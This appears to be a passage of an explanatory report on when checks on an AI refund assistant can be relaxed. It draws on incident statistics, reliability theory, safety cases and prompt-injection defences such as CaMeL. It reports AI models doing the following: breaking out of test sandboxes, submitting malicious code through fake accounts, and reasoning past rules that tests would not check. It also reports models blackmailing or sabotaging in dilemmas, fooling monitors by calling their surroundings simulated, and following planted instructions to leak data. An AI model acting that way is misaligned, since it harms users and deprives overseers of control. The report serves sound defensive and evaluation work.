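Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests. In the hacking exercise, though, they did no better than Opus 4.6, so Mythos 5 looks more like an unusually bad model than part of a steady trend. The sandbox results do show fairly steady improvement. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact order or the absolute rates, because the test software is designed to provoke bad behaviour.

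XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The possible explanations are improved training and evaluation awareness, which means that a model recognizes it is being tested.

Anthropic's best evidence that training can reduce biased reasoning comes from an experiment on Mythos 5. It took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it with more exercises that reward stopping when a task is impossible. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. Anthropic now says it was a mistake to leave some early exercises of this kind out of the released model's training, which it did partly because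 they seemed to make the model lazy and staff found the alternative more usable.

Both versions started from the same copy, so training must have caused the difference in score. The exercises might have taught the model to respect limits, or they might have taught it to recognise an impossible task as the kind of test in which it should stop. Only the first would help in a real company's network.

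In Anthropic's hacking exercise, every severely harmful run involved a model that had described its surroundings as fake in some way. The usual worry is the opposite, that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. The newer models concluded that their surroundings were fake less often, which is some evidence against the idea that they behaved well because they had spotted the test. It doesn't rule that idea out, because models' written output doesn't always include everything that influences them. When a model did call the exercise a simulation, it was correct, so its conduct there is an uncertain guide to what it would do elsewhere.

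Training probably explains part of the improvement, but nobody has shown how much of it would carry over to real systems. Outside tests of the newer models would help answer that. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes Mythos 5.1's release as the first time UK AISI was left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

### Why incident counts are not rates

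The 21% rate (nine runs in 43) depends heavily on which uneventful runs are counted, so it doesn't mean the refund assistant will overstep with one customer in five.

| Overstepping runs | Compared with | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Mythos 5's 43 runs in UK AISI's exercise | about 1 in 5 |
| 6 (Anthropic's first three incidents) | About 141,000 hacking-test transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet | 1 in 23,500 |
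| 7 (all four incidents) | About 481 million transcripts from training, testing and other internal work | 1 in 69 million |

The last rate is almost 3,000 times lower than the one above it, and neither is the shop's own rate. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model little chance or reason to break into anything. Anthropic could also have missed cases. It looked first for signs of internet access, so it didn't search for every way of exceeding instructions, and an earlier scan had overlooked the fourth incident.

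UK AISI's nine runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them, so one bad run can lead to several. The same happened on a larger scale at OpenAI, where about 58% of the agents that used the message board joined the attack. That figure is a share of the board's users, not of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

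Test conditions matter at least as much. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT users get. Souly, Kirk and colleagues ran a different kind of test in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They set four models to work as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research.

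Anthropic's training records come closer to giving a rate for small oversteps. Late in training, a classifier flagged 2.0% of Mythos 5's episodes, and 2.5% of Mythos 5.1's, because the model had noticed a rule and then argued its way past it. The most common argument in the Mythos 5 episodes was that the tests wouldn't check whether the model had followed the rule. Splitting a £150 refund in two would be an example of this behaviour. But training includes faulty tasks and rewards for finishing them, so the shop can't assume that the model would overstep in 250 of its 10,000 complaints.

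Figures from real work are scarce. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants the companies to log such cases systematically. Logs would give a better count of incidents, but calculating a rate would also require the companies to publish how much work their agents did without incident, and what access the agents had.

### Which cases output validation would have caught

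The split refund passes every check in the shop's code because the code looks at one request at a time. The shop could catch it by adding up all recent refunds on an order and comparing the total with the limit, but only if a developer has thought of the trick.

Simpler checks would have been enough in the gym case. The booking system could have compared the account making the change with the account on the waiting list, and the date of the class with the booking window. These checks are deterministic, like checking that an order belongs to the customer who is complaining, and they would have blocked both actions whatever the assistant's reasons.

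In the four Claude incidents, the requests were well formed, so checking their form would have found nothing wrong. A list of permitted destinations, enforced outside the model, would have stopped all four, and Anthropic believes that none would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Such a list might not have stopped UK AISI's agent. UK AISI wanted its agents to download tools, so the list might well have included GitHub, where the agent submitted its malicious code. The check that worked was the maintainer's decision to treat a stranger's code as untrusted.

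Neither kind of check would have been enough at OpenAI. The agents were allowed to install software through an internal package service, and they used previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet. Seen from outside, their requests went to a permitted destination. OpenAI concluded that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

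Monitors can miss problems with or without the model's reasoning, as Anthropic found when it ran its monitors on the old transcripts. The offline monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the monitor, too, had accepted the model's claims about a simulation. When Anthropic showed it only the actions and their results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. For the internal research model, the monitor flagged nothing when it saw only the actions, and it noticed the harm only because the model had mentioned it. A developer who relies on such a monitor would do better to run it twice, with and without the model's explanation.

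## What evidence would justify relaxing a check

A check is worth dropping when it costs more than the harm it prevents:

```
drop the check if   p × d × L < c
```

Here p is the probability that an action is harmful, d is the share of harmful actions that the check catches, L is the loss when a harmful action gets through, and c is the cost of running the check once.

Suppose the shop starts selling £5,000 ovens to restaurants. Ovens exceed the £100 limit on automatic refunds, so a clerk reviews every oven refund the assistant requests, at a cost of about £2 each. One request in 10,000 is harmful, and the clerk catches 80% of those. The review therefore saves an average of 1/10,000 × 0.8 × £5,000, or £0.40, per refund. That is a fifth of what it costs, so the shop should drop it. A code check that caught the same share for a hundredth of a penny per refund would save 4,000 times its cost.

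Suppose clerks also read every reply before it goes out, because the assistant can see the customer list and might send it to a stranger. The shop estimates that such a leak would cost £1 million. With the same p and d, reading a reply saves £80 on average and costs £2, so the shop keeps this check. The model is equally reliable in both jobs, but the decision differs because the possible loss differs, and that loss depends on what the shop lets the assistant access.

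The figures have to describe the shop as it would be without the check. If thieves learn that nobody reads oven refunds any more, they will send more false claims, and p will rise. Checks also overlap. If a clerk and a line of code both catch refunds for the wrong amount, each looks useless while the other is running, so a shop that did the two calculations separately might remove both. It is safer to remove one check at a time and recalculate after each removal.

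The inequality also accounts only for average losses. If losing £1 million would bankrupt the shop, it has good reason to keep reading replies even when the calculation comes out slightly in favour of stopping.

### How many clean trials it takes

The shop knows what a clerk costs and can estimate its losses. Finding p is much harder, because harmful requests are rare. But the shop can get what it needs from the clerk's log, because the rate r at which the clerk catches harmful requests equals p × d.

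Suppose the clerk has reviewed n requests and caught nothing. Perhaps there was nothing to catch, or perhaps the shop was lucky. If each request independently has a chance r of producing a catch, the chance of a clean record is (1 − r)^n, as in the calculation for repeated attacks. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use the same formula for programs that receive one input after another. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

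```
(1 − r)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
r ≈ 3/n          (because ln(1 − r) ≈ −r when r is small)
```

According to the statistical rule of three, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure, and 99% confidence takes about 4.6 million.

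If 3/n replaces p × d in the inequality, the shop needs a clean record with n greater than 3L/c before it drops a check.

| Check | Loss | Cost per use | Clean trials needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk reviews oven refunds | £5,000 | £2 | 7,500 | 15 months at 500 a month |
| Clerk reads replies | £1 million | £2 | 1.5 million | 12½ years at 10,000 a month |
| Code checks oven refunds | £5,000 | £0.0001 | 150 million | 25,000 years at 500 a month |

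The fewer resources a check uses, the more evidence a team needs to justify removing it. No team will ever have enough evidence to justify removing a check that uses almost none.

Even the oven review is hard to justify dropping. If the figures assumed earlier are correct, there is a 45% chance that the clerk catches at least one harmful request in the 7,500 reviews. One catch raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the shop then needs almost 12,000 reviews. The shop may well spend more than £15,000 on reviews before it can establish that they were unnecessary.

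The rule also applies to published results. Anthropic found that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the failure rate. UK AISI found that five models never overstepped in 44 runs, which gives a bound of about 7%. In Willison's example, 6,000 emails failed to extract a secret from the assistant, which would give a bound of one in 2,000 if the emails were independent. That is close to the one in 2,500 that the shop needs for its ovens, though Willison's assistant had an easier job.

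### What the 1993 studies found about very reliable software

Aircraft engineers faced a much harder version of this problem. The requirement usually quoted for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that no available method could show that complex software is that reliable.

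They consider an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and has watched it run for t₀ hours without a failure. They calculate that, for this observer, the probability of another t hours without a failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give even odds of another thousand. The observer would have to watch for a billion hours to get even odds of another billion. Someone who wants even odds of a million hours but will test for only a thousand must, in effect, believe the program is that reliable before the test begins.

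Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns, because testers first find the faults that show up often. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, almost twelve times as much testing increased the expected time to the next failure by a factor of less than four. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

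Butler and Finelli, of NASA, reached the same conclusion in the same year. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, they calculated that testers should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. This is still the accepted view. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recognises that demonstrating such reliability by statistical testing is very difficult.

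These results are less discouraging for a shop than for an airline. Littlewood and Strigini accept that testing can establish modest levels of reliability, and one harmful refund in 2,500 is a modest level. Butler and Finelli also found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days instead of a million years. The refund assistant is a little like this, because the shop can run it on last year's emails far faster than customers wrote them. But Butler and Finelli add that somebody must judge whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. At £2 an answer, checking three million trials would cost the shop £6 million.

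A laboratory can run far more trials than a shop, and models can check many of the results. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after its cybersecurity incidents. If none had contained a failure and all had resembled real use, the rule of three would put an upper bound of one in 160 million on the failure rate. For a laboratory, meeting the rule's assumptions is therefore harder than running enough trials. The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they are drawn from the same conditions as later use, and that somebody notices every failure.

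### Where the assumptions fail

A clean record on 7,500 honest requests bounds the assistant's error rate on such requests but provides very little evidence about manipulation. Littlewood and Strigini require test inputs to be statistically representative of real ones, whereas a thief looks for emails that make the assistant fail, and can keep trying. The shop needs people to attack the assistant on purpose to test its resistance to manipulation. If they fail, that is evidence only about attackers of similar skill.

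Conditions also change when nobody is attacking. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to use a measurement from one environment to predict reliability in a different one. Suppose the shop collects its clean record while restaurants buy their ovens outright, and then starts selling through a leasing company. The person who complains is then no longer the person who bought the oven. The record doesn't show whether the assistant would handle these complaints just as well.

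Updating the model also restarts the count of clean refunds. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. The only way they saw to regain confidence was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. The shop needs 15 months of clean oven refunds, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 5 in July, so a shop that always used the newest model would never get that far. Keeping the old model would preserve the count, but the shop would miss whatever the new one does better, including resisting attacks.

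The good record of earlier models is limited evidence about a new one, even when the same laboratory built it with the same methods. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this kind of argument. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and there was no prior reason to expect success or failure, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten well-behaved models, the chance that a laboratory's eleventh behaves well would be 11 in 12. A one-in-twelve chance of a bad model is high for a system that can pay out money. Littlewood and Strigini think even this estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of resemblance for software. Claude Mythos 5 was more aggressive in hacking tests than the Claude models before it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* lists as a limitation of its argument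 the possibility that relevant abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

The assumption that errors are independent fails too. Suppose the shop has a second copy of the model check every refund, and each copy is wrong once in 1,000 requests. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong only once in a million. But if the second copy repeats half of the first one's errors, both are wrong once in 2,000. Engineers tried a similar idea by having separate teams write the same program, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. According to Littlewood and Strigini, experiments found an improvement, though much less than independence would have given. Teams made similar mistakes, and some inputs were harder than others, so when one version failed, the other was more likely to fail. Two copies of one language model have far more in common than two teams of programmers.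 Likewise, 7,500 rewordings of 50 complaints are closer to 50 independent trials than to 7,500.

A failure that nobody notices gets counted as a success. For example, a stranger who receives £38.50 by mistake may not complain. Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents missed one of the four because it relied on an AI agent. If a reviewer misses half of the failures, the upper bound on the true rate doubles to 6/n. The shop can measure how many the clerk misses by adding a few deliberately wrong requests to the clerk's queue. Without such a test, the log may be clean only because the clerk has stopped reading the requests.

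Evaluation awareness makes even a large and varied test hard to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that an analysis of the model's internal activity found signs that it was treating its situation as a possible test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Discarding those transcripts would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.2/n, which is tolerable, but they are unlikely to be a random 29%. In the model's written reasoning, clear cases of this awareness came mainly from the most extreme scenarios and from those that hinted at a test, and evidence about catastrophes has to come from extreme scenarios.

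Even the direction of the error is unclear, since Mythos 5 went ahead with attacks while writing that everything around it was simulated. The clerk's log mostly avoids this problem because it records requests from real customers, so it is better evidence about oven refunds than a laboratory's test. But it contains nothing about situations that have never come up in the shop.

### How far alignment training carries over

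Nobody can test every situation, so a laboratory's case for a low p depends on its training carrying over to situations it didn't train on. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of this, mostly on older Claude models. The tests used fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things 22% of the time.

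Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant had behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more such examples it fell to about 1%. However, training on situations like the test did not improve the model's results on separate audits of its general conduct.

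The researchers then tried new examples that looked quite different from the test. In these, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the assistant has no decision of its own to make. The new examples gave the same result on the test's dilemmas with about a 28th as much text, and the model also did better on an older version of the audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate went back up to 19%.

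Two models with the same excellent score can therefore deserve different amounts of trust. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. Yet Kutasov and colleagues report that, in situations very unlike that training, it misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. They call training on the test risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Before using a laboratory's figure as p in the inequality, the shop should find out whether the laboratory trained the model on anything resembling the test.

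The same work reports that Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. That had been enough for models that people used mainly for chatting, but it didn't prepare Claude 4 for dilemmas in which it could act. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the training chats helped the model improve faster on these dilemmas, even though the chats never required using the tools. Evidence that a model gives customers honest answers is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave with access to a payment system.

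Other results are encouraging for faults that can already be measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods to reduce ten such faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer behavioural audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. OpenAI has reported that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improves a model's behaviour broadly. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced this on one open model but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

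Lindsey (2026), who also works at Anthropic, is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December, seven months after Kutasov and colleagues, Lindsey says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Kutasov and colleagues show that good training can carry over to very different situations, which is compatible with Lindsey's point that it often doesn't. Kutasov and colleagues also describe a perfect score on their dilemmas as "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations". For an ordinary complaint about an oven, the shop can reasonably expect the training to carry over, and can soon check this in its own log. It has much less reason to expect this in a strange case, such as two instructions that can't both be followed, and it will have few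 logged examples to learn from.

### Safety cases

Because each piece of evidence comes with so many conditions, engineers in other fields write the whole argument down. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. In certification by checklist, a developer follows prescribed practices and the regulator assumes that they work. A safety case instead requires the developer to show that the system itself meets its goal, and critics can challenge any step.

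A small one for the shop might have as its conclusion that, without the clerk's review, harmful oven refunds will cost less than £2 per request on average. It would rest on claims like these:

1. Clerks caught no harmful request in the last 7,500, and they did catch the wrong requests that the shop planted to test them.
2. Those requests came from the same kinds of customer, with the same kinds of complaint, as the shop expects next year.
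3. The model, its instructions and its tools have not changed since the count began, and will not change without a new count.
4. Hired testers failed to obtain a false refund, and customers have to log in before they complain, so a thief can't easily make thousands of attempts.
5. Ordinary code still limits each refund to what the customer paid and sends it only to the card that paid.

The last claim is the most valuable because it remains true however the model behaves. Without it, one bad request could cost any amount, no matter how many trials had gone well. *Design for Validation*, a NASA paper, gives the general rule that engineers should design a system so that its reliability doesn't directly depend on quantities nobody can measure accurately. Nobody can accurately measure how often a model will misbehave in a situation that has never arisen, so the limit on losses should depend on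 something measurable, such as the price of an oven.

This is arguably stricter than what society asks of aircraft. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, although its head of avionics admitted that the authority couldn't fully verify some aspects of the software. Littlewood and Strigini also agree that very reliable complex products exist. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes out of service per year, until a large failure in January 1990. But people learned how reliable those switches were after deciding to install them, from the record of very many copies in use. Before a system has such a record, its builders can still justify using it by keeping the design simple and changing little at a time, but a new language model is neither simple in design nor a small change from earlier systems.

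Anthropic's August *Risk Report*, with its numbered claims, is close to a safety case for catastrophic risk. Because the argument was written out, METR could accept its conclusion while judging the evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. That review may catch errors in the reasoning, but it is weak as independent evidence about Claude models, as is any model's check of related models.

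Combining different kinds of evidence raises confidence less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini considered a product that had completed a long test without failing and came from a team with a good record. Each fact makes the other more convincing, but neither is strong enough to make the combination dramatically better than the test alone.

### What interpretability and outside audits could add

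Interpretability research studies a model's internal calculations directly instead of inferring them from what the model writes. It is useful for a safety case mainly because it can fail in different ways from a behavioural test. If a model behaves well only because it has detected a test, its output may look perfect, but its internal activity may still reveal the detection, as in the 29% of transcripts from Mythos Preview.

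This is becoming more important because models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, Anthropic claimed that models couldn't easily work against oversight, partly because they had done badly on tests of unwritten reasoning. That evidence applied to July's models and has weakened within months. A safety case therefore needs an expiry date, or at least a list of the model versions it covers.

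Interpretability can't yet certify that a model has no bad aims. Lindsey describes Anthropic moving from the long-term project of fully understanding how models work to research that helps with current safety problems. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams now use their methods more to look for particular problems, and finding none doesn't show that a model has no problems.

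The value of an outside audit depends on what the auditors can access. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers from March 2025, describes an experiment in which teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. A team with access to the training data and unrestricted use of the model found it, but a team with only ordinary customer access did not. The shop also has only customer access, so its failure to find a hidden objective would be almost no evidence that none exists.

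The review of Anthropic's report by Jurkovic and colleagues is at the shallow end of this range, because they worked from the report alone. They agreed to do it before Anthropic announced deeper access for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future. An audit that let outsiders run their own tests on the model, read its training data and examine its internals would be much stronger evidence that p is low, at least as far as p depends on the model's own conduct. The shop still wouldn't learn from it how often the assistant confuses two ovens.

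### Which checks evidence could retire

Better evidence about the model's conduct could help retire only the checks that exist partly because of doubts about that conduct. To retire the others, the shop would have to change its own software.

| Check | What would retire it | Could alignment evidence do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that compares the assistant's stated intentions with its actions | Deep outside audits of the current model version, including its use of tools, and a log in which the monitor finds nothing | Yes, for the most part |
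| Second model that reviews the first one's decisions | A log showing that it catches nothing that code and clerks would miss | Partly, because it also catches honest errors |
| Clerk's review of oven refunds | 7,500 clean reviews on one model version, with failed attacks by hired testers | Only alongside the shop's own records |
| Clerk's reading of replies that could leak the customer list | 1.5 million clean replies or, far sooner, taking away the assistant's access to the list | Not in practice |
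| Comparison of each refund with the order record | A payment provider that enforces the same limit | No |
| Parameterised database query | A design in which no text from the model or a customer reaches the database | No |
| Encoding of summaries on the clerks' web page | A page that no longer displays text from the model or a customer | No |

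## How permissions can be tied to measured trustworthiness

The calculations so far cover only keeping a check or dropping it entirely. The shop could also drop the clerk's review for £20 refunds, keep it for £1,000 refunds, and bring it back for all refunds after a bad week. Graduated permission means widening or narrowing a system's access in this way, according to its measured record.

Unlike a one-off approval of a £150 refund, which covers only that refund, a graduated permission covers refunds that nobody has requested yet. The shop therefore needs evidence about the assistant and not just about one refund, and the clerks' approvals and refusals provide it. A permission that the shop grants once, at launch, isn't graduated either, even if the shop tested the assistant carefully first, because the assistant's later behaviour can't change it.

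### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend starting an agent with a small set of actions, for instance in a sandbox, and increasing its access and independence in phases. They advise operators to evaluate the agent continuously and use the results to decide when to widen or withdraw its access. The agencies also want automatic triggers that restrict an agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly, and trust scores that fall when it does something anomalous. They say agents must not be able to change their own privileges.

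The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the Centre's parent agency, repeated this advice in July after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It says autonomy should increase "only as confidence and assurance measures mature". It also lists strong model alignment as one of several supports an agent should have, along with safety testing and security controls.

The agencies give no numbers, such as how many successes should earn an agent more access. Operators who already use such schemes tend not to publish their numbers. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair network faults at a major cloud provider. The agents have five levels of authority and move up through sustained good results on measures such as how often engineers override them. If an agent fails too often on one type of fault, it drops to a lower level for that type only. Malik,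 who works at Microsoft Azure, reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood faults alone, but doesn't give the thresholds. The setting is also easier than the shop's, because the system requires every action to be reversible, and the shop can't easily reverse a refund.

### Privileges that fall with the source of the text

A model's good record doesn't make a stranger's email safe to obey. The privilege-drop rule, which David C passes on from an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, addresses this by giving a model only the outsider's privileges while it reads an outsider's email.

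The rule forbids the refund assistant only while customers have no right to issue their own refunds, and the shop decides whether they have that right. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) discuss a furniture retailer whose chatbot files returns and cancels orders, which customers could also do themselves on the website. They suggest having customers log in, or restricting the chatbot to one customer's data for the whole session. If the kitchenware shop lets any logged-in customer claim up to £100 on their own order, the assistant can pay Ruth Hale £38.50 using only her rights. A thief who manipulates the assistant then gains nothing they couldn't have got through the website.

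If Ruth Hale forwards a message from a courier, the model reads text from two parties, so the lower set of rights should apply. Because the application resends the whole conversation each time, the model's rights have to stay low until a new conversation begins.

### How CaMeL enforces limits by the origin of data

Most agents can't apply the rule selectively, because everything they read ends up in a single passage. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, keeps the sources apart. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it builds on a two-model design that he proposed in 2023. In the shop, it would work like this:

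1. A privileged model receives the shop's instructions and a description of the tools, but never sees the email. It writes a short program that sets out every step.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line.
3. When a step involves reading the email, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model that has no tools. This model returns a value in a fixed format, such as an order number.
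4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, a policy that the developers wrote examines the tool, its inputs and their tags. It allows the call, refuses it or asks a person.

```
email   = read_email()                                    from: customer
number  = quarantined_model("Which order?", email)        from: customer
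damaged = quarantined_model("Damage reported?", email)    from: customer
order   = look_up(number)                                 from: shop, customer
if damaged:
    issue_refund(order, order.paid)
```

The hidden line about £3,850 reaches only the quarantined model, which can return only an order number or a yes or no. No wording can add a step to the program. But a customer can still lie about the damage and so steer the program into the branch that pays. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*

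The tags can block legitimate payments. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension of CaMeL in which a calculated value takes the tag of its least trusted input. One of its example policies blocks a payment if the recipient or the amount depends on untrusted data. That policy would block every refund in the program above, because the shop finds the amount by looking up a number from the email. The developers would have to write an exception that treats the amount as the shop's own data once code has confirmed that the order belongs to the logged-in customer.

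A mistake in any exception can let an attack through. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proposes a programming language that makes exceptions explicit, so that reviewers can find them. The paper also reports gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For example, CaMeL doesn't tag a variable when the program skips the line that would have changed it, so an attacker can learn a secret by seeing that the variable stayed the same.

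CaMeL also trusts the initial request, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists as a weakness. If the shop's developers passed in the customer's email as that request, the privileged model would read the email and CaMeL's protection would be lost.

### What CaMeL costs

Agents complete fewer tasks under CaMeL, largely because the privileged model has to write its program before it sees any results. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave 112 multi-step professional tasks to teams of agents, using five models. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

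Other tests found larger losses. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the SecureClaw system. SecureClaw's developers adapted CaMeL for the test themselves, so the result may understate how well CaMeL can perform. Garby and colleagues report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of tasks it completes on a banking benchmark. Their own agent, which always enforces its rules, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without the checks and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

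CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent instructs another. In an example from Peters-Gill and colleagues, three agents were each running CaMeL. The first fetched job applicants' details from a database that contained a planted instruction. The second, a coordinator, summarized the details in a request to the third, which sent messages. The third agent treated the whole request, including the planted instruction, as coming from its user, and emailed the details to the attacker. The researchers solved the problem by making agents pass data through a separate channel from instructions. Across the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channel.

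These averages exaggerate the benefit for a shop with a strong model. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks, and only 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. Most of the improvement came from the older GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score doesn't show that it would resist attackers who adapt. Still, for £38.50 refunds, stopping the last 1.5% of attacks doesn't seem worth completing 13 fewer tasks in every 100. It might be worth it for a tool that can send out the customer list, because CaMeL's limits also apply to attacks nobody has thought of yet.

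### Combining record, source and reversibility

The agencies advise operators to tie an agent's permissions to its record and to classify actions by how reversible they are. CaMeL ties permissions to where the data came from. A simple rule can combine all three. Like the shop, the rule is invented for illustration, and no agency or standard prescribes it.

```
permission = the lowest of:
    the level the assistant has earned through its record
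    the level of the least trusted input behind the request
    the ceiling for an action that is this hard to reverse
```

The shop's code applies the rule to each request, in addition to its existing checks on the order and the amount.

It matters that the rule takes the lowest level instead of adding the levels up. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) simulates a scheme that uses a sum, in which an agent's score is 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk. Each quantity runs from 0 to 1, and the score determines which of six levels the agent has. A rise of 0.4 in trust therefore offsets an increase in risk from zero to the maximum. In the shop, months of correct kettle refunds could entitle the assistant to act on a stranger's email.

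*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) also avoids a single score. It divides an agent's authority into several dimensions, such as spending limits and which actions need approval. The person responsible for the agent sets a ceiling that no evidence can raise.

A laboratory's alignment evidence can help only with the first line of the rule. A model's alignment, however good, doesn't establish who wrote an email or make a payment easier to recover.

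### A four-level ladder for the refund assistant

The shop could give the assistant these levels:

| Level | Refunds without a clerk's approval | Record needed to reach it | Falls one level after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft | None | Starting level | |
| 2. Small | Up to £20 | 60 clean reviews of requests up to £20 | 2 wrong refunds in the last 100 spot checks |
| 3. Standard | Up to £100 | 300 clean reviews of requests from £20 to £100 | 2 wrong refunds in the last 300 spot checks |
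| 4. Large | Up to £1,000 | 3,000 clean reviews of requests from £100 to £1,000 | 1 wrong refund above £100 |

The assistant drops straight to Level 1 if it follows a planted instruction, if it tries to get around a limit (for instance by splitting a £150 refund into two of £75), or if the shop changes the model, its instructions or its tools.

The review counts come from the earlier inequality for dropping a check. When a review costs £2, the shop needs at least 1.5 clean reviews for every pound of the new limit. The ladder requires twice as many because many complaints are alike and so aren't independent trials. If an assistant makes a harmful request once in 1,000 times and the clerk catches every one, it has a 94% chance of passing the test for Level 2, 74% for Level 3 and 5% for Level 4.

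A manager must approve each promotion, but demotion is automatic. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) uses the same arrangement, with a separate level for each skill. It also requires an agent's correction rate to be lower than it was three review periods earlier. Taken literally, this would block an assistant that had never needed a correction, since its rate can't fall below zero. The ladder described here therefore requires a good record but not an improving one.

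The shop also has to assign levels to inputs and actions. It might give Level 1 to text from an unverified sender, Level 3 to text from a logged-in customer and Level 4 to text from its own clerks. An immediate refund to the card used for the purchase could have a ceiling of 3, because the money is hard to get back. A refund that the shop holds for 48 hours could have a ceiling of 4, because a clerk can still cancel it. A payment to a new bank account could have a ceiling of 1.

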